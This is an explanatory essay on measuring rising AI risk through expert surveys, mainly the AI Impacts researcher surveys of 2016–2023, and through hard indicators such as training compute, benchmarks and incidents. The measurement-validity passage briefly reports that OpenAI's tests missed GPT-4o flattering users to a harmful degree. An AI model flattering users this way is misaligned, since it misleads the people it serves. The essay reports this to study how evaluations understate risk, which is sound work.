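# Expert surveys and hard indicators as measures of rising AI risk

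## What surveys and counts measure, and how a signal leads or lags

People use two kinds of evidence to judge whether artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming more dangerous. A perception measure is based on what people say they believe, fear or expect, such as the average probability that a panel of researchers gives to a catastrophe. A hard indicator is based on something counted or tested, such as the computing power used to train a model, its score on an exam, or the number of accidents in a database. Governments and AI companies use both when they decide how cautious to be.

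The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, sorts the dangers of AI into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons; malfunctions, up to the loss of human control over AI systems; and systemic effects, such as disruption of the labour market. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may impose useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive proof may leave people unprotected. Measures of rising risk matter because they might justify action before such proof exists.

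Expert surveys and hard indicators, like all measures of AI risk, measure it only indirectly. In safety engineering, risk combines the probability that a harm will occur with the severity of that harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, and relates it to the work of Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The EU's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same way, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Probability and severity both concern a harm that has not happened yet. People can record a disaster after it happens, but they cannot directly observe how likely one is. If the chance were 10 per cent a year, nine years in ten would still pass without a disaster, and each of those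 years would look just as it would at a chance of one in a million.

Other industries, such as aviation, come closer to being able to estimate the probability of severe failures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that US aviation regulators want failures that would prevent a safe landing to have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate this probability because they can list the ways an aircraft fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that this is not possible for general-purpose AI, which operates in open-ended settings.

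### The chain from compute to harm

Developers use computing power to train a model, which gives it capabilities. People then use the model, and some of those uses cause harm. Each hard indicator measures one of these stages.

The chain starts with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, and puts stricter duties on its provider, if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Capability comes next. Evaluators measure it mostly by scoring models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and sometimes with uplift studies, which compare people who attempt a task with and without an AI model's help. At the deployment stage, analysts can measure exposure, or the opportunity for harm, by counting users or conversations, for example. Some of the most informative deployment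 figures are not public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking the share of code that AI agents write inside the leading companies, a figure the companies treat as proprietary. The chain ends with incidents, events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The exact definition depends on the database, and many incidents are never recorded in one.

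Koessler and colleagues describe a trade-off between how easy a measure is to obtain and how well it tracks risk. Training compute is easy to measure and can even be forecast early in development, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capabilities are a better proxy but harder to measure. Direct estimates of risk would be the ideal basis for decisions, but they are still too unreliable, so the researchers advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and warns that it may become a worse proxy for risk.

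There is evidence that the link between training compute and capability has already weakened. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

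The later links are looser. Touzet and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk and that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output, because it leaves out who the attackers are, what they aim at and which route leads to harm. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack in which each stage can succeed only if the earlier ones did. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack needs a workable plan, a scarce material and a successful release, with chances of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.5, each given success at the previous step. The attack then has a 0.001 chance of success. An AI model that raises the chance of a workable plan to 0.8 raises the chance of success to 0.004, and a test of planning skill would detect the gain. If tighter controls in the same year cut the chance of getting the material to 0.0025, the chance of success falls back to 0.001, so the risk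 per attempt is unchanged even though the capability indicator has quadrupled.

### Three kinds of survey question

Surveys skip the chain because respondents can give their opinions directly about the outcome at its end. The kind of result depends on the question, and three kinds are easy to confuse because all of them can be reported as percentages.

One kind of survey question asks people to rate their concern about AI, and pollsters publish the share who choose "very worried". Later events cannot prove such an answer wrong. The answer blends how likely a person thinks harm is, how bad it would be, how often the subject has come up lately and how much they trust the authorities to cope, so two people who agree on every probability can still give different answers.

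Some surveys ask for the probability of a far-off catastrophe, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100. The answer is a claim about the world, and it is expressed in the same terms as risk, as a probability attached to a harm of stated severity. But nobody can check it in time to use the result, and a single outcome would barely help show whether a forecast of 5 per cent was better than one of 20. Answers from repeated surveys are also hard to compare. If the end date is fixed, the period covered shrinks from one survey to the next, so a steady answer can hide growing alarm about each remaining year. If the question uses a phrase such as "within fifty years", the period moves forward with each survey.

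Surveys can also ask for forecasts that resolve, such as the highest score any model will reach on a named benchmark by the end of next year. Researchers can then compare answers with outcomes and learn whose judgement deserves weight. But the questions that resolve soon mostly concern compute, test scores or adoption, which lie early in the chain. Forecasting test scores well gives some reason to trust a person's judgement about catastrophe, though how much is hard to say. Surveys therefore have a trade-off much like the one Koessler and colleagues describe for indicators, because nobody can check the answers to the question closest to the risk.

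### Validity and bias

Psychologists developed terms for judging tests of things they cannot observe directly, such as personality, and these terms also apply to measures of AI risk. A measure has construct validity if it measures what its makers intend. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to tests of language models and divides it into narrower kinds. Content validity means that the tasks cover all the important parts of the thing being measured. Convergent validity means that the results agree with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity means that they stay distinct from measures of different things. Criterion validity usually means agreement with an outcome that everyone accepts as the real thing. There is no such outcome for catastrophic AI risk, because no such catastrophe has occurred.

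Researchers can still test whether a measure predicts the next step toward harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to do this for misuse, since careful uplift studies take months and new AI models appear far faster. Researchers would fit a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, using older AI models for which both exist, and apply it to each new release. They would run new human trials as spot checks or whenever the prediction crosses a preset limit. This would show which benchmarks predict real help to a wrongdoer, but not whether more help leads to more attacks.

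Both agreement and disagreement between measures are weaker evidence than they seem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined fifty-six benchmarks to see whether those said to measure similar concepts correlate, and whether those said to measure different ones can be told apart. It cautions that benchmark makers often leave the concept vague, so a weak correlation may reflect the concept rather than a fault in the measurement. Similarly, when a survey rises while an indicator stays flat, one of them may be faulty, or they may be measuring different things.

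To show that risk is *rising*, analysts need a measure that is consistent over time as well as valid at one moment, so that a change in the figure reflects a change in the world. Smith (2005), in *The Laws of Studying Societal Change*, written for the US General Social Survey, gives the first rule as "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." He recalls a question that researchers asked in Detroit in 1955 and again in 1971. The answers seemed to have shifted a great deal, but the differences came from the coding and vanished when the 1971 coders recoded the raw answers from 1955.

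His second rule is that a question with the same wording sometimes stops measuring the same thing. Between 1946 and 1950, Americans asked whether their country would fight another war within ten years took this to mean something like the Second World War. After fighting began in Korea, pollsters had to specify a "world war". The meaning of "AI" can drift in the same way, because the systems people associate with the term keep changing. A survey's average can also change when different people answer, even if nobody has changed their mind.

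A measure with a constant error can still show a trend correctly, even if every level is wrong. If a database catches half of all harmful events each year, true totals of 100, 200 and 400 appear as 50, 100 and 200, and the doubling is still visible. An error that changes over time can distort the trend as well. If the true total stays at 100 while the database catches 20 per cent of events in the first year, 40 in the second and 80 in the third, the recorded count doubles each year only because record-keeping has improved. An error that multiplies every figure by the same factor preserves growth rates, while one that adds the same amount to every figure preserves differences. A panel that over-represents pessimists can therefore still reveal a trend, provided that it does so to the same degree in every round.

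Hard indicators suffer from changing bias too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so evaluations tend to understate worst-case risk. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed that its model GPT-4o flattered users to a harmful degree. The trend would still be accurate if testers always missed by the same margin, but they have no reason to expect that. Similarly, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that scores on the ECI, a capability index that combines many benchmarks, depend on which benchmarks are included, the software around the model and the computing power allowed per question. If those conditions favour newer models, part of any apparent acceleration or slowdown comes from the testing. Benchmarks also become saturated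 when models score too high for the test to distinguish between them, and from then on scores stay flat even if the models improve. Smith's survey had the same problem with questions on racial equality that nearly everyone had come to answer the same way. Its designers asked old and new questions side by side for a time so that they could match the two scales before dropping the old one.

### Leading and lagging

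A leading indicator changes before the harm it is meant to warn of, and a lagging indicator changes only after the harm has begun. Whether an indicator leads or lags therefore depends on which harm is meant. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) found that even specialists in industrial accidents use the terms inconsistently. In the British safety regulator's guide, for example, the share of alarms that fail when inspectors test them is leading by one definition and lagging by another. Hopkins recommended counting harmful events if they are frequent enough to give a meaningful rate, and counting more frequent precursors if they are not.

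However, precursors help predict a harm only if they are related to it. Before the explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, the plant had an excellent record on minor injuries but managed its major hazards badly. Slips and falls have little to do with explosions, and common, small AI harms may be an equally poor guide to rare, large ones. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Enhancing workplace safety* describes a review that found mixed and generally weak evidence for leading indicators in workplaces, so calling a measure a leading indicator gives little reason to think it predicts harm.

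Economists have the cleanest method for testing whether a signal leads or lags. The OECD publishes monthly indices meant to turn before the economy does, and *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators* (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012) explains how it picks their components. Statisticians shift each candidate series in time against a reference series, in this case economic output, to find where the two match best. The accepted candidates include surveys of business expectations, so a measure of perception can lead.

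In an invented example of the procedure, series A might be a panel's rating of danger or a test score, and series B would be a count of harmful events.

| Year | A | B | A one year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 22 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 18 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 16 | 4 |

Correlation runs from −1, when two series move in opposite directions, through 0 to 1, when they move in step. Pairing A and B from the same year gives a weak correlation of 0.33. Pairing each B with the previous year's A gives 0.99, while pairing it with the following year's A gives −0.07. A leads B by a year, which also shows in their peaks, in year 3 for A and year 4 for B.

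Real data are rarely so clear, and five or six yearly points are seldom enough to establish a lead or lag. By a common rule of thumb, given in Minitab's *All statistics and graphs*, a shifted correlation is significant when it exceeds 2/√(n − k), where n is the number of points and k the size of the shift. With six points, the threshold is 0.89 for a one-year shift and exactly 1 for a two-year shift, which no correlation can exceed. *Leading Variables and Associated Variables*, a statistics lesson, compares monthly figures for houses started and completed in the United States from 1968 to 2023. Builders start a house before they finish it, yet with trend and season removed, the correlation peaks at only 0.285, with starts four months ahead. By the same rule, a correlation that weak needs more than fifty points to be significant, or more than fifty years of a yearly survey.

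A shared trend causes more trouble. If A and B both rose in a straight line, their correlation would be 1 at every shift and would not show which came first. The usual remedy is to compare changes from year to year, but six yearly points give five changes, and a shift of one year leaves four pairs, so the significance threshold is 1 again. Dean and Dunsmuir (2016), in *Dangers and uses of cross-correlation in analyzing time series*, warn more generally that series in which each value resembles the one before can produce spurious leads. According to a formula in the lecture notes *Vector Time Series and Spurious Correlation*, if two unrelated series each keep 80 per cent of any deviation from one year to the next, the error of their correlation is a little over twice what the simple rule assumes. It would then take about 19 yearly points before even a perfect match could pass the threshold.

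Yearly figures also cannot reveal a lead of less than a year. The OECD aims for a lead of six to nine months, which is one reason it prefers monthly series. In AI, where new models arrive every few weeks, a warning six months ahead would be useful, but it would appear as no lead in a yearly survey.

The worst gap is the lack of a reference series, a record of past events against which to test an indicator. Economies have passed through many recessions, so the OECD can reject an indicator that missed several or signalled some that never came. Large-scale AI harm has no such record. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold set to trip before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. These evaluations can lead capability, which the company can measure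 afterwards, but judging whether they lead harm requires reasoning about how that capability would cause harm. According to Gyomai and Guidetti, the OECD requires similar reasoning even where data are plentiful, and accepts a series that has always moved first only if there is also an economic explanation.

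## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking AI researchers nearly the same questions each time. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round. A journal version with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) includes more about the earlier rounds.

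The 2024 results have apparently still not come out, so the newest published answers date from October 2023. In July 2025, Grace replied to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results "should be out soon." Late that year they were still "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's reply to critics of the survey's methods.

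In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the people who had published there the year before, and 738 replied, a response rate of 17 per cent. For 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. It found working email addresses for 18,459 authors, offered each $50 to complete a questionnaire of about 15 minutes, and received 2,778 replies, or 15 per cent. The 2016 response rate was somewhat higher. The 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers as the full sample, which suggests that the rounds can be compared despite the wider pool.

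### What the surveys ask

Two questions concern the arrival of human-level AI. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is achieved when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions cover what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

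Half of the respondents name the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arrival. The other half give the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 years for full automation of labour). AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages all the curves, year by year. The date newspapers quote is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50 per cent, though few respondents may have named that year.

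Respondents assume that HLMI will eventually exist and divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also answers one of three randomly assigned questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. One specifies no time limit or mechanism, another specifies that humans fail to control advanced AI, and a third, added in 2023, covers only the next 100 years.

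### The dates moved

The table gives the main results of the three published rounds.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
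| Extremely bad outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Want AI safety research to have higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

(The journal version gives 2136 for the 2016 forecast of full automation.)

Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved thirteen years earlier, measured by the year in which researchers thought it had a 50 per cent chance of having arrived. It had moved by only one year in the previous six. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier over the same period as the thirteen-year shift. Both shifts are statistically significant among the respondents who were asked to name years, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain them.

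Forecasts of concrete achievements changed much less. Thirty-two tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, appeared in both rounds, and Grace and colleagues found that their 50 per cent dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Compared with 2016, however, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later, while the date for HLMI had moved earlier. The surveys therefore give conflicting evidence on whether researchers expected faster progress in 2023 than in 2016.

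The timing of the jump also casts doubt on the survey's use as an early warning. Training compute grew steeply from 2016 to 2022, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed. The date then moved during the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters on AI risk. Researchers may have been reacting to visible products and public debate, which would make their forecasts a lagging indicator of capability. But three rounds at uneven intervals cannot settle this, because they would have missed a shift that later reversed, such as one in 2020.

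### The 5 per cent that stayed put

The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in all three rounds, but researchers may still have become more worried after ChatGPT. People answer in round numbers, so opinion can shift without moving the median. In 2023, 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, and 38 per cent gave it at least 10. The median would have fallen below 5 only if eight more respondents in a hundred had answered below 5, and would have reached 10 only if twelve more had answered at least 10. In 2022, 48 per cent gave at least 10, so two or three more in a hundred would have doubled the median.

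The mean answer to the general question fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023, but the means for the two extinction questions asked in both rounds barely changed. The mean went from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent on the version that specified no mechanism, and from 20.5 to 19.4 per cent on the version about loss of control. Part of the fall on the general question may come from a difference in who finished the questionnaire. Only 73 per cent of respondents finished it in 2022, compared with 95 per cent in 2023, and if those who gave up in 2022 were less worried than the rest, the 2022 mean was too high.

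The 5 per cent figure may also be less stable than three identical medians suggest. In 2019 a separate team asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same five outcomes, and Grace and colleagues report that the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent.

Risk could be rising even if this figure stayed constant. The general question asks people to assume that HLMI will exist, so it measures how dangerous they think it would be, whenever it arrives. The median answer was the same in 2023 as in 2022, but the 2023 respondents expected HLMI thirteen years sooner. Together, the 2023 answers imply more risk before the middle of the century than the 2022 answers did, although the survey did not ask anyone to combine them.

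The spread matters as much as the middle. These are the 2023 answers to the four questions about the worst outcomes:

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | – |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
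| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

The standard deviations are larger than the means. A long tail of high answers pulls the mean up to three times the median, and one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25 per cent chance. Respondents therefore barely agree on the order of magnitude of the risk, even when the result is summarised as "AI researchers think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction".

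Respondents also gave extinction through loss of control a higher median and mean probability than extinction from advances in AI overall, which is inconsistent because the first is only one way the second could happen. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and the 3.2-point gap in means is nearly three times its standard error, so the wording probably caused it. Naming a mechanism seems to make the outcome easier to imagine.

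Similarly, an extremely bad outcome should include extinction, but respondents gave it a mean probability well below the means for the extinction questions. The format may explain this, because someone dividing 100 points among five outcomes may leave less for the worst one than someone considering it alone. Some respondents may also consider permanent disempowerment bad but not extremely bad. AI Impacts accepts that it is unclear how much of the probability concerns literal extinction, and reports that some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster.

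### Tasks, jobs and the form of the question

The largest framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording alone, comes from the two definitions of human-level AI. In 2023 the forecasts for HLMI (machines can do every task) and FAOL (machines can do every job) were 69 years apart, and the gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022. The two forecasts should be close, because any occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every job.

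Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents give later dates for FAOL than for HLMI, but they point to several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of a hard case, they may well give a later date. They may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or think about adoption despite instructions not to.

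If the two questions do refer to the same event, at least one of the dates must be badly wrong, and the survey gives no way to tell which. Respondents who have to name a year also give earlier forecasts than those who have to name a probability. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and his medians show the size of this difference.

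| | Asked for years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Asked for the chance within a set time |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Respondents put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) either 20 or 40 years away, depending on whether the question asked them for a number of years or a probability. AI Impacts gives both versions of the question equal weight because it does not know which is more accurate.

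Adamczewski's reanalysis changes the published analysis in four ways. He treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and weights them equally. He takes the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean. He uses more flexible curves, because the original type has two parameters and cannot always pass through three points. He also plots the range that contains the middle half of respondents, instead of a random handful of individual curves and a confidence interval for the average. That interval is narrow because the sample is large, and a casual reader could easily mistake it for agreement among respondents.

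The mean and median differ widely when opinion is lopsided. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 2, 5 and 80 per cent, the mean is 29 per cent and the median is 5. A few confident respondents pull the mean up for early dates, while a minority who think automation will take many centuries or never happen pull it down for late dates. This minority is why the original method, in Adamczewski's rerun, does not reach an 80 per cent chance of full automation until 2843.

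| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The new curves made little difference, so nearly all the change comes from combining the questions and using the median. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. His date of 2073 is a compromise between inconsistent answers, and there is no special reason to think it is right. But he does show how much the result depends on choices made after the survey closed. Reasonable changes in processing moved the 50 per cent date by 26 years, twice the much-discussed shift between 2022 and 2023. Respondents differed from one another by even more. For automation by 2048,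 a quarter of them gave a chance below 1 per cent, and another quarter gave one above 60 per cent.

He also found that, among the first twenty papers Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint, seven reported a date for human-level AI. Six of them gave only the more alarming HLMI date, and one gave both that date and the later FAOL date.

The shift between 2022 and 2023 still holds, because AI Impacts used the same wording and processing in both rounds, and a constant error does not change a trend. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts for HLMI, 34 years from respondents who had to give probabilities, was shorter than the 37 years implied by all respondents together in 2022. Adamczewski reanalysed only the 2023 data, so the size of the shift under his method is unknown.

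### The researchers who did not answer

Eighty-five per cent of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate worry in the field. A gap of about nine percentage points between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to change the best-known figure, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome. Among respondents, 58 per cent put that probability at 5 per cent or more. If fewer than about 49 per cent of non-respondents held that view, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5 per cent.

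Grace replies in the AI Impacts document that worried people had little opportunity to select themselves into the survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and payment and repeated reminders drew in people with no special interest. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, and on average 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it, so few people can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. She acknowledges that researchers who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but only 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

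Her most persuasive evidence is that respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or similar disempowerment. People who have hardly considered the topic are unlikely to have taken the survey because of it, so committed campaigners probably did not produce the median. People who find such questions silly may still have stayed away. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons. Only twelve answered, two of whom mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

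AI Impacts also compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents using public information. Researchers in industry were only 61 per cent as likely to reply as the average, women 66 per cent, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69 per cent. Researchers in Asia were 84 per cent as likely, which would bias the results in the opposite direction from the one critics suggest, because respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI about eleven years sooner and gave a median of 10 per cent for extinction or disempowerment. These comparisons can detect only differences visible in public profiles. Grace herself suggests a better test, which is to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the extra respondents answer differently.

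Non-response casts more doubt on the exact figure than on the broad finding. About 1,560 people who had published at leading AI venues gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome such as human extinction. Even if every non-respondent put the chance at zero, those 1,560 would be about one in twelve of everyone contacted.

### Whether researchers can forecast

Even a representative sample of AI researchers could be wrong about the future, as Grace and colleagues largely concede. Their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and earlier research has found that specialists often forecast poorly in their own subject. The answers differ so widely that many must be far from the truth. If small changes in wording move the average by decades, the average is a poor guide to the date.

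People unused to small probabilities may also write "5 per cent" when they mean something much smaller. In a study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the researchers showed them the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace answers that a person who believed in a one-in-a-million chance and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, and that the many answers of 10 per cent and above would be hard to explain as mistakes of this kind. She also notes that she knows of only one study that found the effect, and that AI researchers are more used to numbers than the people in that study. Her argument about whole numbers is good, but it does not settle whether the respondents had any stable figure in mind before they read the question.

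Her more general defence is that governments have to guess about the future whether they regulate a technology or leave it alone. She thinks the guesses of a few thousand informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. The survey also refutes the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about catastrophe. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and as a reason for more careful analysis.

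That defence supports using the survey as evidence that the danger deserves investigation. It gives much weaker support for using the survey to judge whether the danger is growing, which requires either accurate estimates of the risk or a long, consistent series. The survey has produced three data points so far. Its forecasts for concrete tasks could in principle give respondents a track record, but the survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year *if it chose to*, so even these forecasts can be hard to score.

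### Other experts, other questions

Several more recent surveys covered different kinds of expert. Each headline number differs from the 5 per cent in the outcome, the date or the people surveyed, so none is a direct update to it.

The highest figure comes from people who work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in that field asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent. The answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50.

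The summit's question covers disasters from any cause over about 74 years, while AI Impacts asks only about AI, over 100 years. Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10 per cent but still saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The choice of respondents probably matters most, since few people would make a career of existential risk if they thought it negligible. After the results came out, a commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, then circulated memos arguing for some of the priorities the survey later found. An organiser accepted that this could have had an effect, but thought it was small.

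The AI Impacts data show a milder version of the same pattern. In 2023 the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent among respondents who had thought little about the subject and 9 per cent among those who had thought about it a lot. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about the risk may lead people to take it more seriously, or people who already take it seriously may think about it more. The first explanation would be a reason to trust the summit's 25 per cent more than the researchers' 5 per cent, and the second would be a reason to discount the summit's figure. A survey that questions each person once cannot separate the two, but one that questions the same people repeatedly, as the forecasting panel LEAP does, at least shows whether individuals change their minds.

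O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed about 50 per cent more researchers than AI Impacts had in 2023, though with a response rate of 4 per cent, and asked an open question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent raised existential risk, while a larger group wrote about controlling future systems. This share does not contradict the median probability estimate of 5 per cent, because a researcher can believe there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86 per cent thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

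Three other 2026 surveys do not headline a probability of extinction. In June, the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) announced a study, conducted with MIT FutureTech, of 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community. The experts judged AI a severe threat to national security, the financial sector and the information technology sector. They were rating harm to parts of the economy, and a severe threat to banking may fall far short of anything AI Impacts would call extremely bad.

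*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) presents a survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, supported the work. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the survey questioned 111 people between late April and mid-July. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Their answers depend on both the risk they perceive and the risk they would accept. An official who sees a 1 per cent risk and tolerates none belongs to the majority, while one who sees 10 per cent and would accept 20 does not. A larger majority in a later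 survey could therefore reflect either greater perceived danger or less willingness to accept risk for American leadership.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reported in November on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The nearest earlier figure is from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 35 per cent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27 per cent chose the current speed and 38 per cent chose faster progress. These figures do not establish that support for slowing rose from a third to more than half, because the 2023 question concerned the speed of AI progress worldwide and did not offer stopping as an option, while the 2026 question concerned frontier development. To show that opinion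 had moved, AI Impacts would need to put its 2023 question to the same population again.

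## Training compute as a measure of risk

Training compute has one of the longest records of any hard indicator of AI progress, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have made it a trigger for safety requirements. However, most leading developers no longer publish how much they use, so anyone following the trend has to rely on estimates.

### How outsiders estimate compute

One method starts from the hardware. An analyst multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each, by the length of the training run and by the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a typical case, because the company withheld the model's size, hardware and compute when it released the model in March 2023. That July SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reported that OpenAI had used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at a utilisation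 of 32 to 36 per cent. An A100 performs at most 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, so the middle of each range gives:

25,000 chips × 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second × 8.2 million seconds × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The reported ranges alone give an estimate of 1.9 to 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. But the figures came from a leak, and errors in them multiply. If the chip count, duration and utilisation could each be wrong by a quarter in either direction, the range widens to 0.9 to 4.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which starts just below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

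The other method counts the arithmetic operations in training. Each token (a word or piece of a word) takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, to check both methods. Six times the parameters times the tokens is 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the same as Meta's own total. Meta also reported 30.8 million hours of chip time, which gives 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> at the utilisation assumed for GPT-4. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation would have given an estimate 45 per cent too high. Both methods work better for the main training run than for the refinement that follows, because developers say little about how much compute they use for refinement.

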